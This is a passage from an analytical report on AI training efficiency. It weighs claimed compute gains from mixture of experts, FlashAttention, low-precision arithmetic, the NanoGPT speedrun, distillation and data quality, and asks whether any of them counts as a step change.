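Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts at 2× or less. They relied on earlier comparisons rather than their own experiments, because routing is hard to study in tiny models. Riquelme and colleagues found slightly less than 2× for image recognition in 2021, and equal-compute results from 2024 suggested substantially less. Muennighoff and colleagues reported a larger gain that year, but they did not hold compute equal. Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023, so they leave out most of the recent work on using many small experts.

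The Switch Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2021, sends each token to a single expert. Sanderson and colleagues take its gain to be about 7×, the speedup its developers reported over a dense model with the same number of operations per token. The Switch model had 7 billion parameters and the dense model had 200 million. This comparison overstates the gain, because a developer with seven times the compute would train a larger dense model, which would reach the same performance sooner than the 200-million-parameter one.

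DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, which is a gain of 2.5×. But the two companies used different training data, and Meta had deliberately overtrained its model. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a dense model of the best size would have needed about half of Llama 2's compute to match it, which cuts the gain to as little as 1.3×. DeepSeekMoE used 2.8 billion, or 18%, of its parameters on each token, a much larger share than later models use.

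Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group made a cleaner comparison in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained more than 300 models to find out how the gain depends on design, and from these predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, using about a seventh of the compute.

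Both models were trained on a trillion tokens, more than the best split of their compute between model size and training data would allow. If the corrected Chinchilla formula applies to this data, a larger dense model trained on less text could have matched the 6.1-billion-parameter one with two-thirds of the compute. The gain over the best dense model would still be at least 5×, and probably more, because the expert model was even further from its own best split.

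Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) give the highest estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They fitted a formula to more than 100 training runs and calculated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Their models' feed-forward blocks held 64 times as many parameters as those of a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so only about 2% of all parameters were active.

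Krajewski and colleagues also varied the size of the experts. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) explains that the designer splits every expert into G smaller ones and has the router choose G times as many. The number of operations in the experts stays the same, but the router has more possible combinations. With 64 experts and one choice, a token has 64 possible paths through a layer, while with 128 half-sized experts and two choices, it has 8,128. By their published constants, splitting each expert into 16 accounts for a factor of about 2, before counting the extra computation for routing, and the other factor of ten comes from having experts at all.

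| Comparison | Parameters active | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review (Gundlach and colleagues) | varies | at most 2× | Mostly older designs |
| DeepSeekMoE and Llama 2 7B | 18% | 2.5× | Different data, overtrained baseline |
| Switch Transformer and a small dense model | 3% | 7× | Dense model too small for the budget |
| Equal data (Tian and colleagues) | 5% | 7× | Neither model at its best split |
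| Fitted formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | 2% | 20× | Small models, extrapolation |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how sparse the models are. Tian and colleagues lowered the share of active experts from 100% to 0.8% while holding the operations per token fixed, and the loss kept falling. A single number for "mixture of experts" therefore covers designs with quite different gains. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws and shows that none of them includes all of total size, active size, data, expert size and shared experts.

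### Whether the gain grows with the budget

In 2022, Clark and colleagues predicted that the gain would shrink with scale and that dense models would overtake expert models at very large sizes. They had trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues attribute that prediction to the fixed amount of text, which left the largest models badly undertrained. When they chose the best amount of text for each model, the gain grew with training compute, from 20× at 10^20 FLOP to more than 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP.

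The 40× figure is hard to believe. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would need about 43 times as many operations per token, so a 40× gain would mean that using every parameter on every token hardly helped. The formula also puts the irreducible loss at 0.47, while other groups' estimates for web text are mostly between 1.7 and 2.0. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP it predicts a loss of 1.37, lower than those groups think any model could reach, although losses on different datasets are not strictly comparable. The largest expert model in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters, fewer than 100 million of them active, and would have taken at most about 7 × 10^19 FLOP to train.

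Tian and colleagues found that the gain rose with compute for every design they tested, at budgets between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They tested the 7× prediction at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, well above that range, which is better support than a fitted curve alone. Forethought cites both sets of results in arguing that the gain depends on scale and probably exceeds 2×, so its view is not separate evidence. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents. Under those conditions, the gain from a given design would stay about the same at every budget.

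Even the steepest of these claims implies that the gain grows slowly. If it doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, and compute budgets grow 5× a year, the doubling takes about seven years. That adds 10% a year to training efficiency, far less than the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs adds.

### Memory and communication

Operation counts leave out the main drawbacks of the design, such as the extra memory it needs. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 1,250 GB at 16 bits each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need about 70 GB. Training takes several times more memory in both cases, because the optimizer keeps running averages for every parameter. Running the trained model also requires the extra memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded even though each token uses only a few.

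No single chip can hold that much, so DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. In each of 58 layers, every token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculations. The engineers wrote software that did both at once, and they limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Without the overlap, a 7× saving in operations would have made training only about 3.5× faster.

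Using smaller experts also increases routing time. In one experiment by Krajewski and colleagues, splitting each expert into eight gave the fastest training in wall-clock time. Splitting each into 16 was slower, because the added routing took more time than the better choice of experts saved.

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha of Amazon calculated how these overheads limit sparsity. They fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion parameters. For a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the law predicted the lowest loss for the sparsest model in the range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive on each token. But four machines could not finish training that model within the five-day limit, because too much of the chips' time would be wasted. With the same machines and deadline, a less sparse model reached a loss 0.031 lower.

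The usable gain therefore depends on the cluster as well as the algorithm. It can grow without a new kind of model, as developers buy chips with more memory and faster connections or write better communication software.

### Eight years from invention to general use

Shazeer and colleagues introduced mixture of experts to language modeling in 2017 by placing a layer of experts between LSTM layers. Researchers moved the idea into transformers over the next three years. The Switch Transformer then simplified the routing and changed how training starts so that training is less likely to become unstable.

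The advantage was visible in 2021, but developers had reasons to hesitate. Routing was awkward to program and could fail in training, and Clark and colleagues' results suggested that the benefit would fade in the largest models. Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE made the design more popular among developers of open models around the start of 2024, though Meta still chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B that July. A year later, Tian and colleagues called mixture of experts a dominant architecture for large language models, and Moonshot AI was using it for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

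A 7× gain equals 1.8 years of progress at 3× a year. Spread evenly over eight years, it raises the field's efficiency by only 28% a year, so it could account for part of the ordinary trend without appearing as a jump. The gain also came gradually, as researchers found better ways to balance the load across experts, then split the experts into smaller ones and activated a smaller share of them.

The change can be much more abrupt for a single developer. A company that already has the software and moves straight from a dense model to a very sparse one gets most of the 7× gain in one training run. That is still below a threshold of 10×, or of two years of progress at this rate. Only the 20× estimate, worth 2.7 years, would exceed both thresholds.

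### DeepSeek-V3 and the reaction to it

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. Sanderson and colleagues calculated its gain of about 11× over Llama 3.1 405B from chip-hours, and counting operations gives a similar figure. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, as it did Llama 3 8B, the run took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

The comparison is between two whole systems. DeepSeek had its own training data, with extra mathematics and programming, and it used a different form of attention. It also trained the model to predict two tokens at a time and did most of the arithmetic at low precision. DeepSeek's own tests of the models before any fine-tuning include a third model, Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 72B, that helps to show how much the experts contributed:

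| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | dense | dense | experts |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 72 billion | 37 billion |
| Text prediction, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 52.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH, competition problems | 49.0 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

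Qwen2.5 has less than a fifth of Llama's parameters and does not use mixture of experts, yet it beat Llama on tests of knowledge and mathematics and came close in programming. Most of DeepSeek's advantage over Llama on such tests could therefore come from data and other parts of the recipe. On text prediction, which is closer to what the scaling laws measure, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched Llama with an eleventh of the compute, while Qwen was far behind.

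It is uncertain how much of that 11× comes from mixture of experts. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses 2×, or perhaps 3× for DeepSeek's version, which would leave a factor of about 4 to 5 for everything else. If mixture of experts accounted for 7×, as in the Ant Group comparison, everything else would account for only 1.6×.

In January 2025, a month after releasing V3, DeepSeek introduced R1, a reasoning model with the same 671 billion parameters. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, as many investors had concluded that leading models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Coverage often cited a training cost of $5.6 million, which *LLMs4All* (2025) repeats in its history of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had calculated that figure for V3's final training run alone, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and had said that it excluded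 earlier research and experiments.

Comparing only Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 makes the gain look more sudden than it was. The comparison shows an 11× gain in five months, which is 2.2 years of progress at 3× a year and would put DeepSeek about 1.8 years ahead of schedule. But DeepSeek had already used the same attention and expert designs earlier in 2024 in V2, a model with 236 billion parameters. The methods new to V3 had little effect on text prediction. In tests on a model of V2's size, predicting an extra token improved the score from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, and the new way of balancing the experts' load improved it from 0.656 to 0.652.

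Using Llama as the baseline also made the jump look larger. DeepSeek reported that V3's chat version performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not published how much compute they used to train those models. If either company had made similar savings earlier, outsiders could not have seen such savings until a competitor published its own numbers.

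## FlashAttention and low-precision arithmetic: timed training runs

FlashAttention and low-precision arithmetic shorten training runs without reducing the number of operations. Each has typically sped up whole training runs by less than 2×, and the chip's maximum speed limits how much further either can go. Gains in a public speed contest have also been small, with one recent exception of almost 6×.

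### Why chips wait for memory

An AI chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory beside its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from main memory. If it performs fewer than about 300 operations for every byte it reads, its arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

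Multiplying large matrices easily meets that requirement because the chip uses each number many times, but the softmax step in attention doesn't meet it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a single attention calculation produces 67 million relevance scores, which fill 134 MB at two bytes each. A simple program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those to average the values. On an H100, these four transfers take at least 0.16 milliseconds, while the matrix multiplications could finish in 0.035 milliseconds if each key has 128 numbers.

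FlashAttention, which appeared in 2022, avoids these transfers by working on small blocks of queries, keys and values that fit in the fast memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole text, which the program doesn't know until it has seen every block. It therefore keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far (m), a sum of exponentials (s) and a weighted sum of values (o). For each new block with scores x_j and values v_j, it calculates

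m' = max(m, largest x_j)

s' = s × e^(m − m') + Σ e^(x_j − m')

o' = o × e^(m − m') + Σ e^(x_j − m') × v_j

After the last block, the program divides o by s and writes only that result to main memory. Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 0, so m = 1 and s = 1 + 0.368 = 1.368. If the next block has a score of 2, the program multiplies the old sum by 0.368 and adds 1, which gives 1.503. The highest score then has a weight of 1/1.503, or 0.67, the same as if the program had processed all three scores together. Apart from rounding, the method gives the same answer as ordinary attention.

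The compute-equivalent gain is still only about 1×, because FlashAttention even adds some operations by recalculating the attention scores when the program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

### From faster attention to faster training

FlashAttention makes the attention step 2× to 4× as fast as PyTorch's older default method, according to Sanderson and colleagues. (PyTorch is the most widely used software for training neural networks.) Their own training runs sped up by less, because attention is only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when a part that took a share p of the original time becomes k times as fast:

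overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The last two columns of the table use this formula to calculate how much of the original run attention must have taken.

| Model | Time before | Time after | Speed-up | Attention's share if it became 4× as fast | Share if 2× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 million parameters | 106 min | 83 min | 1.28× | 29% | 43% |
| About 110 million parameters | 484 min | 320 min | 1.51× | 45% | 68% |

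If attention took 29% of the time, making it instantaneous would speed up the run by only 1.4×. The measured savings equal three to five months of progress at a rate of 3× a year.

FlashAttention's benefit depends on the length of the text relative to the width of the network, so it doesn't necessarily grow with model size, even though the bigger model saved more here. For a text of n tokens and a network of width d, calculating scores and averages takes about n/(6d) times as many operations as the rest of a layer. This ratio is 22% for the smallest GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens and a width of 768, but only 3% for GPT-3, with 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288. At GPT-3's width, a text of 131,000 tokens would raise it to 178%. FlashAttention therefore matters most for long texts, and it also makes them more practical because the program no longer has to store the full table of scores.

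Later versions have mostly adapted the method to new chips. FlashAttention-2 (2023) roughly doubled the speed of the original and reached 50% to 73% of the maximum speed of Nvidia's A100 chip. On the newer H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35%, and FlashAttention-3 (2024) raised this to as much as 75%. FlashAttention-4 reaches roughly 70% on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each version was a substantial improvement on the chip it was written for, but the share of maximum speed reached has barely risen since 2023.

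### Training with fewer bits

Until the late 2010s, most researchers trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers. Halving the bits in each number halves the memory and data transfer it needs, and chips with suitable circuits can then do about twice as many operations per second.

The drawback is rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a training step should add 0.001 to a parameter of 1, the result rounds back to 1, so the parameter would still be 1 after a thousand such steps. Training programs avoid this by doing most multiplications in 16 bits while keeping a more precise copy of the parameters for the updates.

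With 8 bits the rounding is coarser, and with 4 bits a number can have at most 16 values. The software therefore divides numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so that one large number doesn't cause all the small ones to round to zero. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision.

Amdahl's law limits these gains too. If matrix multiplications take 80% of a run and 8-bit arithmetic doubles their speed, the whole run becomes 1.67× as fast. Microsoft's FP8-LM project reported a similar gain in 2023, when 8-bit training of a model the size of GPT-3 ran 75% faster than a standard 16-bit system. A 75% speedup equals about six months of progress at 3× a year.

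Training at lower precision can require slightly more operations. DeepSeek found that the loss in its 8-bit tests stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16 bits. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, making up a 0.25% difference takes about 5% more compute, which is small compared with the gain from faster arithmetic. In 2025, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4 bits, and it scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro as an 8-bit version. This shows that 4-bit training can work at that size, but not how much time it saves in a complete run.

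### The ceiling on speed

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a program achieves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that utilization can't exceed 100% and that a number can't be stored in less than one bit, so these optimizations can't produce exponential growth for long.

Nanochat is an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, for training a small chatbot cheaply. An example run in its Mintlify documentation performs 4.33 × 10^19 operations in 10,949 seconds on eight H100 chips. That is 494 trillion operations per second per chip, or half the 16-bit maximum, so better software could at most double the run's speed unless it also reduced the number of operations or the precision. If each halving of precision doubled the speed, going from 32 bits to 4 would make training 8 times as fast, and going from 4 bits to 1 could add at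 most another factor of 4.

Optimizations can also lead analysts to count the same progress twice. In the essay's example, a company's utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it connects more chips, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5× as fast, but someone who multiplies that by the growth in the number of chips will overestimate total progress, because utilization is no higher than it was at the start. The same error can occur when a new chip supports lower precision, since the extra speed already appears in the chip's specifications.

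### Multi-query attention

Multi-query attention (2019) also reduces memory traffic, but almost all of its benefit comes after training. A transformer normally runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values.

To generate each new token, a model must read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, these take up 9.7 GB for 2,048 tokens at 16 bits. Sharing one set of keys and values among all 96 heads would reduce that to 0.1 GB. During training, the model processes all the tokens together, so the chip can do much more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

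In the original tests of multi-query attention, which Sanderson and colleagues summarize, training time per token fell only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, while the decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12× speed-up. Translation quality was about the same. But when Sanderson's group trained its 50-million-parameter model with it, the compute-equivalent gain was 0.67×, so it made training less efficient. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality while still saving memory. One lets small groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek's version stores them in compressed form.

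A twelvefold gain in generation speed would pass a threshold of 10×, but it counts as an inference improvement. It affects training only when the model has to generate text during training.

### The NanoGPT speedrun as a sample of step sizes

Most lists of innovations leave out small improvements, but the NanoGPT speedrun keeps a public log of every record (KellerJordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). Volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes.

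By October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, had cut the time to 6.7 seconds, about 400× faster than the original. The log contains 92 steps between successive records, not counting changes in how the organizers measured time:

| Speed-up over the previous record | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Under 1.02× | 54 |
| 1.02× to 1.10× | 27 |
| 1.10× to 1.50× | 9 |
| 1.69× | 1 |
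| 5.95× | 1 |

The median step was 1.01×. That figure partly reflects the contest's rules, since volunteers can submit even tiny improvements and can combine several changes in one record. The largest steps say more about how often big gains occur:

| Date | Time before and after | Speed-up | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 s | 5.95× | Hints from a table of word sequences |
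| 2026 | 67.6 to 39.9 s | 1.69× | At least six changes to the model, optimizer and code |
| October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 min | 1.47× | Several changes to the architecture |
| June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 min | 1.43× | Better learning rate and rotary encoding |
| November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 min | 1.43× | Longer texts with more efficient attention |

In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon's first appearance gave a 1.26× speedup. FlashAttention-3 arrived in a record that was 1.03× as fast as the previous one, but the contest had already switched to another efficient form of attention. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 3 of the roughly 28 seconds saved to FlashAttention-3. Engineering accounted for 9 of the 28 seconds, and changes to the model or its training accounted for the rest.

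Lower precision also helped only a little. Switching some calculations to bfloat16 gave a 1.05× speedup, and a record that introduced 8-bit arithmetic in the final layer, along with two other changes, gave 1.08×.

### The sixfold step

Brunborg got the largest gain by using the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The language model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

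Training in the contest had been getting about 2.5× faster per year since the end of 2024, so a 5.95× gain equals about two years of progress at that pace. This gain is a step change within the contest if the threshold is two years of progress, but not if it is a 10× gain.

This result is weaker evidence of a step change in language-model training generally. The table draws on about 50 times the 0.73 billion tokens that a record-setting model needed in early 2025, so much of the gain comes from access to more data. The table helps especially with passages that also occur elsewhere on the web. On some passages from sources such as *Moby-Dick* and the Bible, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the one with hints had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. But Brunborg notes that most of the overall gain came from more ordinary text and short, common phrases. A large model trained on trillions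 of tokens would already have learned many of those phrases, so the hints would probably help it much less.

Earlier gains in the contest carried over only partly to somewhat larger models. By mid-October 2024, the small model trained about 3.5× as fast as at the start. When KellerJordan scaled up the same recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, the resulting model matched GPT-2 on one test at 2.5× lower cost than with the standard program.

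The contest's second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, shows how many small improvements can look like a single innovation. A later version of *Modded-NanoGPT* lists a starting time of 5.8 hours and a first record of 29.3 minutes. This 12× speedup came from applying the methods of the small track, where volunteers had accumulated a 15× gain over almost eight months. The next six records on the larger track improved the time by only 1.2× in total.

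### From $43,000 to $73

Nanochat, which uses many ideas from the speedrun, shows how such gains add up over a longer period. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training that cost about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

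*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning methods | 5× |
| Optimizations such as FlashAttention | 2.5× |
| Total | 600× |

These figures are guesses that fit the total, not measurements of each part. If they are about right, learning methods and data together cut the required compute by 40×, or 1.7× a year. Better data probably matters more here than it would if the target were loss, because nanochat trains on selected educational text and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning.

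The project continued to make small improvements. A run that introduced 8-bit arithmetic took 2.91 hours instead of 3.04, although it also used a different model size. According to the documentation on Mintlify, 8-bit arithmetic slightly reduces learning per step but makes each step much faster.

### How quickly developers adopted these methods

FlashAttention spread faster than mixture of experts because it gives the same results as ordinary attention, so developers could use it without redesigning their models or searching for new settings. PyTorch included it in March 2023, less than a year after its publication, and Sanderson and colleagues describe it as a primary algorithm in leading language models. Even with such fast adoption, a gain of 1.3× to 1.5× would not have put the field ahead of a trend of 3× a year.

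Lower precision has spread more slowly because developers need chips that support it and evidence that training will remain stable. 16-bit training became standard over several years. Nvidia's H100 brought fast 8-bit arithmetic in 2022, but DeepSeek-V3, published at the end of 2024, was among the first very large models whose developers reported training with it. Multi-query attention also took about three years to reach major models such as Google's PaLM, despite its large benefit for generation.

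## Distillation, data selection and reasoning training: comparisons on benchmarks

Distillation, better training data and reasoning training account for some of the largest reported gains in AI, several of them above 10×. Most of these gains apply only to certain tasks, were calculated without counting all the compute, or accumulated over years. Reasoning training comes closest to a step change, with a gain of roughly 10× on difficult science and mathematics tests, but about half of that gain came from using more compute for each answer.

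### Why loss is not enough

To compare two architectures, researchers can train both on the same text and see which has the lower loss. This doesn't work when the text differs between models. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it depends on how predictable the text is. A model trained and tested on repetitive product listings might have a loss of 1.5, while one trained and tested on physics textbooks has a loss of 2.5 and is far more useful. Testing both on the same text doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on which text the researchers choose.

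Reasoning training rewards a model for correct answers rather than for predicting the next word, so the model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

Researchers therefore compare scores on benchmarks and convert the difference into compute. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they usually fit an S-shaped curve such as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log10(C)

Here p is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and a and b are constants. If b is 1, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. A small difference between high scores therefore corresponds to a large difference in compute. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 93 right instead of 90 appears to have had about 2.5 times as much training compute.

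### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the text shows the model one correct next token. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, and the student learns to match them by minimizing

−Σ t_i × ln(s_i)

where t_i and s_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i. Suppose the last word is missing from a sentence about the beginning of a beautiful something. Google's language model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world". A real sentence would contain only one of these, so the student learns more from each example.

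Many developers now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text that the teacher model generated. This requires access to the teacher's answers but not to its probabilities.

The basic method of distillation dates from 2006 and got its current name from a 2015 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, a conference rejected that paper, and interest grew only as models became expensive to run. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT from 2019, then became widely used in business and research.

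### DistilBERT and the figure of 3%

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a student model with half as many layers as BERT and 40% fewer parameters. They report that it kept 97% of BERT's performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, though the average scores they list, 76.8 and 77.6, are closer than that. Epoch AI says that training DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute, or 30 to 40 times less.

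The 3% appears to come from comparing DistilBERT's training compute with RoBERTa's rather than BERT's. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They don't say how much compute BERT took, but they mention that RoBERTa took 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT used 2.9% of that. RoBERTa is a later model with a much longer training run than BERT, so the saving relative to BERT must be smaller.

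DistilBERT also started with every second layer copied from BERT, rather than with random weights. Starting with random weights lowered its GLUE score by 4.8 points, almost as much as the 5.1 points it lost when trained without the teacher's probabilities. Neither compute figure includes the training of BERT, which supplied both the layers and the probabilities.

### Counting the teacher's compute

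Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation saves compute and when it doesn't. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. All their models predicted text from the same collection, so in this case loss was a fair measure. A simplified version of their accounting is

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

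The first term is the compute for training a student with N_S parameters on D_S tokens. The second is for running the teacher, with N_T parameters, on the same tokens. The third is for training the teacher on its own D_T tokens.

In the most favorable case, which doesn't count the teacher's compute, distillation needed about a third as much compute as ordinary training. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters achieves this saving with 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 3 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens. Ordinary training to the same loss would take 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

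| Compute included | Total FLOP | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3.0× |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.5× |
| Training both models | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.3× |
| Training both models and running the teacher | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.3× |

A larger teacher takes more compute to run. If the teacher were six times the size of the student, running it would use enough compute to cancel a 3× saving. Training the teacher makes sense if it has other uses. In this example, a developer who stored the teacher's probabilities and reused them would break even after five students.

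Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer trains a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Even if the teacher's compute isn't counted, the saving from distillation disappears once the student's compute budget is large enough, because ordinary training on plenty of text eventually reaches the lowest loss a model of that size can have. That point comes later for larger students. Distillation therefore differs from the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the compute budget.

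Beyond some point, improving the teacher can also raise the student's loss, because the teacher's predictions become harder for a small model to imitate.

### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Minitron models both used distillation during pre-training. Most of the recent attention, however, has gone to distillation after pre-training, especially from reasoning models. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results:

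| Model | Active parameters | AIME, competition mathematics | MATH | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

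Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student took about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Generating them would have taken R1 about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP per pass. The total for one pass is about 0.03% of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. But the student had already undergone all of Qwen2.5's pre-training, so this percentage doesn't measure the compute needed to build such a model from scratch.

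Epoch AI estimates that the Qwen students matched ordinary models with several times less pre-training compute on GPQA, and with orders of magnitude less on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, neither is a good guide to general ability. Epoch AI weakly favors a several-fold gain for broad capabilities. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with 6× fewer tokens, though other changes to its training may explain part of this result.

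By 2026, many developers were using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher provides probabilities for each token. It takes little more compute than reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) shows that both methods run two models forward and update one at every step. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a combination of the two methods soon took less time per step than reinforcement learning alone, because the student learned from the teacher to write shorter answers. The student may not have to write new answers throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that answers collected from the student before training often work better.

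### Moving the frontier or catching up with it

Because the most capable models have no better teacher, distillation mostly affects how fast others catch up.

That effect can be large even without the leading developer's consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorized distillation, which companies use to make small, cheap models, from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, testified to the US Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models.

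Epoch AI still doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a leading developer's compute. Smaller student models lose more of the teacher's capabilities, and leading companies can keep their best models private. Developers trying to catch up also seem to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of tasks.

In a count of step changes, distillation belongs mainly under adoption, because the first model with a given capability has to get it in some other way. Some cases are harder to classify. A company can train a huge model that is too expensive to sell and distill it into its best product, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have done with GPT-4.5 and o3. A developer can also let a model think for a long time and train a faster model on the results. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of R1, so some of its 11× advantage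 over Llama 3.1 405B may come from distillation.

### Better data

Developers improve training data by extracting text more cleanly from web pages, removing duplicates and junk, and changing the mix of sources. They also pay experts to write examples, and they add synthetic data, which is text generated by other models.

An experiment from September 2026 compared the benefits of better data and better model recipes. The researchers picked one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes to the optimizer, normalization and position encoding. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains text from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick the most useful text.

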